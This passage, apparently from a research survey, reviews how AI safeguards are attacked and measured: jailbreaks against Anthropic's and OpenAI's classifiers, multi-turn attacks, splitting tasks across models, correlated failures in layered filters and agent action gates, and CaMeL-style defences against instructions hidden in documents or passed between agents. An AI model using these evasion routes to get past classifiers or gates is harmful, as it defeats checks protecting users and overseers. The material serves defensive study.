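A disguised reply is difficult to catch. If an employee tells a firm's AI assistant to call each customer by the name of a flower, a reply that Rose has cancelled a large order looks harmless to a classifier that reads only replies. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar example, in which an innocent phrase stands for chemical ingredients.

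Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It reads the request, then uses it as context to check the reply as the model writes. This also makes requests split into scattered pieces easier to catch, because the model often puts the pieces back together in its reply.

Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier takes both the request and the reply as input, whereas McKenzie and colleagues hid the request from their output classifier. Hiding the request makes it harder for one piece of text to mislead both the input and output classifiers, while showing it makes disguised replies easier to recognise. A developer could in principle get both advantages by adding a separate output classifier to an exchange classifier, though this would take more compute. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but tested only the exchange classifier.

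Disguises that get an attacker past the classifiers may also make the model's answers much worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. With two of the attacks that scatter the request and disguise the reply, it got 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy less than others.

### What Anthropic's testers found

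Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of the system. The participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. The largest payments ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

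| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

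Four of the attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the first exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the production version without finding any that did.

Most of the savings in computation came from checking in two stages. In the production version, a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computation, and the system combines their scores. Because the probe only decides which exchanges need a closer look, it can raise many false alarms without refusing honest users. Cunningham and colleagues also found less overlap between the judgements of the probe and the classifier than between those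 of two ordinary classifiers.

However, the number of vulnerabilities is small. The production version received 22% of the queries in the first and last rows combined. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, about three of their 14 vulnerabilities should have been in the production version, and chance alone would produce one or none about 15% of the time. Combining the last three rows gives stronger evidence for judging requests and replies together. Those rows contain eight vulnerabilities, compared with an expected total of about 12, and chance would produce eight or fewer less than 5% of the time.

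Even this calculation treats each query as a separate attempt, although one skilled person may send thousands of related queries. Between campaigns, Anthropic also changed the payments and four of the eight questions, and the systems protected different models. The production version is probably more secure than the separate classifiers, but this comparison can't establish that it is almost four times as secure.

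Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

### Tests outside the bounty programme

Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers who weren't competing for the bounties found several universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

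McKenzie and colleagues used their staged approach on Claude Opus 4 protected by separate input and output classifiers. They found a different weakness in each component. The combined attack got harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when they also let a model rephrase the questions. PAP didn't work against Claude Opus 4. Their automated search made no progress on the input classifier until they had found a partial weakness by hand, because the search got no useful feedback while the classifier blocked everything.

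The researchers also got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. A slower check flagged the conversation, but only after the full answer had arrived. OpenAI's system then became stricter with further requests. This hinders an attacker who needs many answers more than one who needs a single missing detail. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. UK AISI doesn't say which version of Anthropic's classifiers it tested. The attack used about 660,000 queries ($330) against Anthropic's system and 800,000 ($210) against OpenAI's. An employee sending 100 messages a day would need 18 years to send 660,000. UK AISI used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban,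 and it notes that repeated alarms would probably get an ordinary account banned. UK AISI took months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with help.

UK AISI concludes that developers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests, rather than only judging each conversation separately. Both companies have since added measures against this particular attack. A company that compares queries between accounts has to avoid the kind of leak that Debenedetti and colleagues found in query filters.

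A narrow jailbreak can still matter. In June 2026, the US government issued a directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the cause as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as the blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted. An attack that gets a model to answer only one or two questions wouldn't appear in the table of high-risk vulnerabilities.

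### Conversations with several turns

Many safety benchmarks send a model one message and grade its reply. A real attacker can continue the conversation, rephrase a request after a refusal, or approach the subject gradually. In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), two researchers at the networking and security company Cisco compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

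Single-message attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.2%, but attacks over several turns succeeded 11.2% of the time. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Single-message results alone would have made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally resistant.

Longer conversations didn't always help the attacker. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns, and the success rate against Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower. When Conley and Chang turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, the success rate over several turns fell by about 45 points. A firm that turned this mode off to get faster replies might not realise that it was also weakening a defence.

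The single-message and multi-turn tests used different attacks, so the number of turns can't fully explain the differences. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions of a finished product. An exchange classifier that sees the whole conversation might stop many of these attacks, while one that checks each message separately would be more likely to miss an attack that builds gradually.

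### Pictures, fine-tuning and other models

A guard also has to cover every form in which the model accepts a request. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-5's input classifier didn't flag harmful requests sent as pictures, although the model could read them. A product that accepts speech could have the same gap, unless its guard can also check audio or receives an accurate transcript. The gap is easy to overlook if one team adds a new form of input to the model and another maintains the guard.

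The fine-tuning interface is another way in, and a 2026 study found that access to one could undo the protection that classifiers provided.

An attacker can also divide a task between models from different companies. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model did the difficult but harmless parts of the task, and the weaker model did the easy but harmful parts. In some experiments a person divided the task. In others the weaker model wrote harmless questions for the capable one and used the answers to complete the original task.

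The pairs produced insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets much more often than either model could alone. The models were from 2024, and newer ones would give different rates. But the capable model received only harmless requests and gave only harmless replies, so even a perfect classifier checking both would have blocked nothing.

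## Measurements of whether safeguards fail together

The attack success rate of a whole pipeline doesn't show whether its layers miss the same attacks. Two 2026 preprints measured this more directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a stack of seven jailbreak defences around a small language model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected actions an AI agent might take and compared how well a set of fixed rules and several language models identified the dangerous ones.

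### Three measures of overlap

Suppose an attacker wants the firm's assistant to reveal a price list and tries two prompts. The first is in Welsh and gets past the input classifier, but the model refuses it. The second is a persuasive story in English that would work on the model, but the classifier blocks it. Each layer fails against one prompt for this goal, but neither prompt gets past both layers. The attacker needs a single prompt that does, perhaps a persuasive story in Welsh, and such a prompt may not exist.

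Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-level overlap | Attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts designed for it | Whether an attacker can reach the same harmful goals past each safeguard |
| Input-level overlap | Sends the same prompts to every safeguard | Whether the safeguards miss the same prompts |
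| Stack success rate | Attacks the complete stack | How often an attacker gets through |

None of these measurements predicts another. In the price list example, goal-level overlap is complete but input-level overlap is zero. The opposite can happen if two safeguards miss the same prompts in a shared test but an attacker working on each one separately reaches different goals. The stack success rate may be lower than goal-level overlap suggests, because a single prompt has to work against every layer, or higher, because one layer can change the text that the next one receives.

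The correlation formula for two layers applies only to input-level overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that in an earlier version of their paper, they measured goal-level overlap but described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs.

### Seven safeguards and several attacks

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because no one can measure whether safeguards fail together if they almost never fail. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is just as old but refuses much more readily. For each model, they used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran every attack three times, with a different random seed each time.

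The guard classifier checked both requests and replies. A likelihood filter blocked text to which the protected model assigned a low probability, and a token-anomaly filter looked for odd text without using a model. Two probes read the protected model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A priming prompt encouraged the model to refuse. The last safeguard, a perturbation aggregator, made four copies of each request with 10% of the characters changed, sorted the replies into refusals and answers, and returned a reply from the larger group.

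The main attack was an automated search that surrounded each request with ordinary sentences and kept the combinations most likely to make the model comply. It adapted to whichever safeguard it faced. Another attack used a language model to rewrite the request itself based on the target's replies. It tried about 24 versions of each request, while the sentence search tried about 720. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on Vicuna and the percentage of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

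| Safeguard used alone | Sentence search | Rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Priming prompt | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Early probe | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Middle probe | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Likelihood filter | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard classifier | 3 | 19 | 26 |

The guard classifier cut the sentence search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. A developer who tested only with this attack would probably keep the guard and drop the rest.

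The rewriting attack got past the guard 19% of the time and succeeded against the undefended model only 22% of the time, so the guard appears to have stopped very little of it. The sentence search left the harmful request intact, and the guard detected it, whereas the rewriting attack made the request look harmless. The difference in computing effort can't explain why the rewriting attack did better against the guard, because it made far fewer attempts than the sentence search.

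The priming prompt had the opposite pattern. It was useless against the sentence search, but the rewriting attack succeeded less often against it than against any other safeguard.

The likelihood filter's results depended even more on the attack. The filter blocked all 100 prompts when Alotaibi and Ahmed added one fixed string of unusual text to every request, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the sentence search. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the fluent prompts. Miss rates therefore depend on both the safeguard and the attack, as do any correlations calculated from them.

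### Correlation with no safeguards present

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured goal-level overlap by recording which of the 100 goals the sentence search achieved despite each safeguard. The guard blocked nearly everything, so its results varied too little for a useful correlation. Among the 15 pairs of other safeguards, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These high correlations seem to suggest that the safeguards have the same weaknesses.

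To test that explanation, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a control in which they attacked the undefended model three times, changing only the random numbers in the search. The average correlation between the successes of any two runs was 0.62. The model had no safeguards, so a shared weakness in safeguards can't have caused this correlation.

Separate attacks probably tend to succeed on the same goals because some harmful goals are easier than others. A weakly trained model might give in to almost any pressure to explain how to write a fake review, but rarely help with a more serious crime. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in software. Two runs that each succeeded on 74% of goals would both succeed on about 55% if they were independent, but with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about 67%.

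Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a correlation above 0.62, and the largest was 0.026 higher. The three control comparisons differed from one another by up to 0.094, so this excess could easily be noise. One of the researchers also relabeled many of the replies that were difficult for the automated grader, without seeing its labels. With the researcher's labels, no pair had a higher correlation than the control.

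Alotaibi and Ahmed then adjusted for goal difficulty, measured by how often each goal succeeded against the undefended model. This removed 71% of the average correlation between the safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama-2.

The Llama-2 results don't establish whether any pair of safeguards has a higher correlation than the control. The sentence search reached only about 15% of goals on the undefended model, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two runs, the control correlation was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the third run undid that apparent confirmation. The 15% figure was probably too low, because prompts the search developed against the aggregator succeeded 42% of the time on the undefended model.

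The safeguards on Vicuna weren't independent, whatever caused the correlation, but the cause affects what a developer should fix. If two filters share a weakness, replacing one of them may help. If both fail mostly on goals that the model is easily made to comply with, training the model to refuse those goals may work better.

### Sending the same prompts to every safeguard

To measure how often safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their searches and ran each one against every safeguard. On Vicuna, neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts, so their correlation of exactly 1 does not show that they have the same blind spots. Both also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model.

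The token-anomaly filter blocked seven prompts and the middle probe blocked 30, so they also changed little. The guard blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in such tests, because without it two inactive safeguards look the same as two active ones that share a weakness.

A high block rate can also overstate how much protection a safeguard adds. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but most of those would have failed without it, and its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model's. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but stopped many more attacks that would have worked. These input-level figures come from a single run on each model, so how much they would vary between runs is unknown.

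### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who lacks the resources to attack the assembled stack might predict how often such attacks would succeed by counting the goals on which every safeguard failed when attacked separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on Vicuna. In the table, the column for independent failures is the product of the separate success rates. All figures are percentages.

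| Stack | If failures were independent | Goals on which every safeguard failed | Best single safeguard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Six, without the guard | 14 | 47 | 65 | 57 |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 53 | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Two probes | 55 | 67 | 73 | 75 |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 55 | 67 | 73 | 76 |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 48 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

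Both predictions were too optimistic wherever they could be tested. Too few attacks got through the full stack to allow a comparison. The six safeguards without the guard let through 57% of attacks, about four times as many as they would have if their failures were independent. They still did better than the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone, so a firm that added the weaker one would have paid for no measurable gain against this attack.

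Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the counted overlap and the measured rate to interactions between safeguards. The control run suggests a simpler explanation for part of it, which is luck in the separate searches. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of goals, but only about 67% of goals succeed in both. Counting shared successes would therefore make two safeguards that do nothing appear to lower the attack success rate by seven percentage points. The gaps for the four pairs were between seven and nine points, so luck could account for most of them.

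On Llama-2, the six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 1.3% from counting the overlap. The best of the six let through 5.3% on its own. No attack got through all seven, but the search had a limited budget, and a longer search might have found one.

### What the stack refuses

The complete stack on Vicuna also refused more harmless requests than its safeguards did separately. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard alone, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

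Two of the safeguards change the model's input, which probably explains the extra refusals. The priming prompt makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator gives it text with some characters changed. A request that the model would answer with either safeguard alone may look suspicious with both.

The seven safeguards often refused the same harmless requests, which should have reduced the total number refused. If they had refused independently, 81% of the harmless requests would have been refused by at least one safeguard, instead of 60%. Interactions in the assembled stack more than cancelled the benefit of this overlap.

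Used alone, the guard let through 3% of the sentence search's attacks and refused 26% of harmless requests. The full stack let through 2% and refused 83%. The six extra safeguards roughly tripled refusals without measurably improving protection against that attack, since the difference was only two attacks out of 300, far too small to distinguish from chance. The benchmark's harmless requests are designed to resemble its harmful ones, so ordinary staff would probably see fewer refusals. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a collection made to test overcautious models.

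### Rules and language models as gates

All the safeguards in that experiment protected one model against jailbreaks. Yang studied gates on an AI agent's actions, like the tool gate in the firm's assistant. Each gate received only a description of the proposed action and returned one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review (refer the action to a person).

Yang compared a rule layer with four language models acting as judges. The rule layer was a set of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, Yang's own software for checking agents' actions. The judges were GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of them dangerous enough that a gate should block them.

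Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss about six of the same actions, or 1.1%, but they both missed 29, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed more on its own, 13.4%, but the rules and Opus both missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Pairing Opus with the less accurate rules instead of Haiku therefore cut the joint misses by three quarters, much as pairing classifier A with C worked better than pairing it with B.

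Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in their misses. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another. This fits Ghanem's argument that using a different vendor is a poor substitute for using a different kind of checker.

### The effective number of layers

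Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate. For two layers with miss rates p1 and p2, the typical rate is the geometric mean, g = √(p1p2), and

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, and they both missed the same 5.18% of actions. The pair is therefore equivalent to ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32 independent layers. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 11.9%, and the same calculation gives −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06 layers. A figure slightly above 2 means that the pair missed slightly fewer actions together than two independent layers would.

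The estimates are quite uncertain, especially the one for the rules and Opus, which rests on only seven joint misses. The 95% intervals are 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges and 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules and Opus. Adding Sonnet to the other two Claude judges raised their total only to 1.47, so the third judge contributed much less than a full layer.

The score also has a minimum that depends on the miss rates. Two equally accurate layers that miss exactly the same actions count as one layer, but the minimum is higher when one layer is much worse than the other. Yang tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Pairs combining this list with a judge scored between 1.91 and 1.97, close to the score for two independent layers. The minimum for those pairs was 1.83 to 1.88, so the scores provide very little information about independence.

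A high figure also doesn't mean that a layer is useful. One of Yang's three collections covers cloud computing and similar subjects, which the standard rules weren't written for. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in that collection. Even if its misses were fully independent of a judge's, it would still miss about half of the dangerous actions that the judge missed.

The main data showed no clear correlation between the rules and the judges, but a formal test couldn't rule out a moderate one, and Yang doesn't claim that they are independent. The separation was weaker on another research team's collection of risky shell commands, where every layer missed most cases. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, closer to independence than pairs of judges, which scored 0.11 to 0.19. But the rules missed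 431 of the 558 commands, more than any single judge did (336 to 407).

Yang also estimated that 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges came from actions that are difficult for any judge, depending on how Yang scored difficulty and counted misses. Like Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, these results can't establish that the rest comes from a shared mechanism.

### An improvement that added nothing

The usual way to improve a gate is to reduce its own miss rate. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud computing, which caught 19 more dangerous actions and lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. This is a clear improvement when the rules are tested alone.

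Yang then looked at what the pack added to a stack. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the missed actions that the rules would catch. The pack caught none. Almost all its new catches were cloud-computing actions that all four judges had already blocked. The crude list of 50 patterns, despite its very high miss rate, caught two actions that one of the groups had missed.

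The pack also made the rule layer look less independent, because it removed misses that the judges had caught and left the joint misses unchanged. The test covered only one pack and 19 actions, so other rules could well do better. But it still shows that a layer can improve on its own test without improving the system.

### Counting a referral as a catch

The results also depend on how a tester counts a "review" verdict. A referral may be as good as a block if a competent person examines every referred action, but it stops nothing if nobody does and the software lets the action through. In most of the figures given so far for Yang's gates, referrals count as catches. They count as misses in the effective-layer figures for the crude pattern list and in the scores on the shell commands.

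GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer. The table shows how the scoring choice affected five of Yang's results.

| Result | Referral counts as caught | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Missed actions it catches when added to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
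| Effective layers when paired with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule-and-judge pair clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversed conclusions, though some are only changes in size. Still, GPT-5.5 can be by far the most accurate judge or an ordinary one, depending on the scoring method. When referrals counted as catches, every change favoured the judge that referred the most actions. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't determine which scoring method is right for a particular firm.

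The company serving the models also didn't always use the one Yang had asked for. An older version of Opus handled 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection but 32% in the collection used to tune the rules. The rules showed little correlation with either version. Still, a tester who didn't record the model names could mistake a change of model for a difference between kinds of action.

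### How far the studies agree

Yang says that the overlap between judges is similar in size to the correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in the earlier, four-author version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. That version used only one run of each attack, so it had no control for the correlation between repeated runs. A later control put that correlation at 0.62, which is well within the range Yang cites. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the overlap has the same cause in both studies.

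The two versions also disagree about the assembled stack. In the earlier one, counting shared failures predicted that 19% of attacks would get through the six safeguards other than the guard, but a direct attack found none that did. Alotaibi and Ahmed now report a prediction of 47% and a measured rate of 57%, so the prediction was too high in the earlier version and is too low in the later one. One likely reason for the change is that the earlier version set its filters' thresholds on the same harmless prompts it used to count refusals. When the researchers set the thresholds on other text, the success rate against the token-anomaly filter alone rose from 35% to 64%. The earlier result of zero also came from a search that never found a prompt acceptable to all six safeguards, which doesn't prove that none existed.

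Both papers are preprints. Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers that adapted to each safeguard, but their target models were small and dated from 2023. Yang used much newer models as judges but included no attacker, and tested Yang's own rules, partly on actions used to develop them. Neither study tested a large commercial pipeline against people who adapt their attacks to it.

An adaptive attacker would probably weaken Yang's best result the most. The rules and Opus together missed only 1.3% of dangerous actions because the rules caught most of what Opus missed. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, just as the fluent prompts evaded the likelihood filter. The rules would then stop nothing, and the joint miss rate would rise to that of Opus alone, which was 10.5% on actions not designed to fool it.

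## What a proof about one component guarantees for the whole system

The miss rates measured so far apply only to the attacks that testers tried. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Papernot gives the example that a test can measure how little a model memorises of its training data, but can't establish that the model has memorised none of it. However, a proof usually concerns one component and rests on assumptions about the others.

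### Certified robustness

*Certified robustness* is a proven guarantee that a classifier's answer on a particular input will stay the same under any change to that input smaller than a given distance, called the radius.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture a stop sign if its score is above zero. One picture scores 3, and the developer has proved that changing a picture by an L2 distance of d moves its score by at most 2d. An attacker must then change the picture by at least 1.5 to bring its score down to zero, so the certified radius is 1.5. Turning two black pixels white changes the picture by √2, or about 1.4, which can't alter the label. Turning three white changes it by about 1.7, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't establish that the original label was right.

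The proof covers changes measured at the model's input, so software that processes the input beforehand can make the proof irrelevant. If a preprocessor doubles the contrast of every upload, a change of 1 in the uploaded picture becomes a change of 2 at the model, which is outside the radius. Developers may also choose a radius on the assumption that people would notice any larger change. An image-scaling attack makes that assumption false, because it replaces the whole picture the model receives while adding only faint noise to the one a person sees.

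### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy puts on one record's influence can apply to any procedure that uses a dataset, not only to training a model. In the formal definition that Papernot gives, a procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

Suppose a firm asks its staff whether they have ever shared a password. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has shared a password says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't says it 25% of the time. One person's true answer therefore changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The firm learns little about any individual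 but can still estimate the overall rate. If 40% of a large staff say "yes", about 30% have shared a password.

The definition assumes nothing about what an attacker knows or can do, but it does assume that one person's data changes only one record. That assumption was false in the earlier experiment where a deduplication filter let one picture affect 256 training examples.

Papernot pointed out in 2018 that security had no equivalent definition. Developers could say informally that a model should do its task and nothing else, but nobody knew how to state this precisely. Some designers of AI agents have since aimed for a narrower guarantee about which actions an agent can take.

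### How CaMeL limits an agent

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025. It extends Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two language models, so that the one that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant to summarise a supplier's contract and email the summary to the contact named in it.

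1. A *planning model* receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the contract. It writes a short program that opens the contract, gets a summary and the contact's address, and sends the email.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from the contract, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
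3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the contract inherits the contract's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The first two steps protect the agent's *control flow*, meaning which actions it takes and in what order. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to email the price list, the planning model never reads it, so it can't add that step.

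The labels and policies protect the *data flow*, the values that go into each action. The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the contact's. A policy can prevent this by refusing any address that came from an untrusted document. But the employee asked the assistant to use the address in the contract, so this policy would also block the employee's request.

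### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software. Its attacks are instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the tasks when there was no attack, and five of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, it stopped all 588 attacks in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model.

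The fixed plan provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also prevented almost half of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed. They would probably matter more against attacks designed to target the data flow, which AgentDojo's standard attacks don't target.

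Two of the five successful attacks involved a task in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file contained, so the attacker could again choose the action.

According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported two successful attacks in their own evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a document, and the attacker had replaced the document. The designers put this case outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

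CaMeL needs a model that can write working programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL, three similar defences and their own design, CapLite, on 15 open models, most of them small. All five defences use software to enforce a plan or a set of permissions. The last column gives the number of tokens used per attempt at a task.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens |
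|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions for the tools | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of the tool calls it will make | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A list of proposed actions | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT enforce limits that the agent's own model wrote, so a mistake by the model can let an attack through. In CaMeL, a mistake by the model usually results in a program that fails to run. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was much slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

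CapLite gets its permissions from the tools' descriptions and the user's request. It fixes the list of actions that change something, such as payments and emails, before the agent reads any untrusted data. It then rejects any recipient, amount or destination that the user didn't state, unless the user confirms it. Its guarantee doesn't cover the wording of a message or reply, so Xu and colleagues didn't count one attack goal that only required the agent to include a certain sentence in its answer.

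### Where these guarantees stop

Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's labelling. When an instruction that depends on a secret changes a value, CaMeL labels the value as secret. If the program skips that instruction, the value keeps its public label, even though the unchanged value can reveal the secret. The second gap arises because the loop that obtains a new program after a failure runs outside the software that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could learn the secret one bit at a time.

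To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language and used a proof checker to verify that untrusted data can't affect trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Both successful attacks replaced a document that described a payment. They worked because the language lets a plan *endorse* chosen data, or treat it as trusted. Without endorsement, the agent would block these attacks, but it also couldn't make a legitimate payment described in a file.

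CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator instructed both. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept this text away from their planning models. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email, even though the guarantee held for each agent separately.

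Peters-Gill and colleagues considered systems in which agents can call one another and pass on what their tools return. They proved that in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source, some request will let untrusted text influence an agent's plan.

The proof shows that an attack exists, but not that it is common. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it. All the remaining successes came from text passed between agents, and an attacker who targeted this route would probably succeed more often. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents send instructions and untrusted data separately, no attacks succeeded.

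These tests used CaMeL without policies, so the results measure only the performance lost by planning in advance. On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

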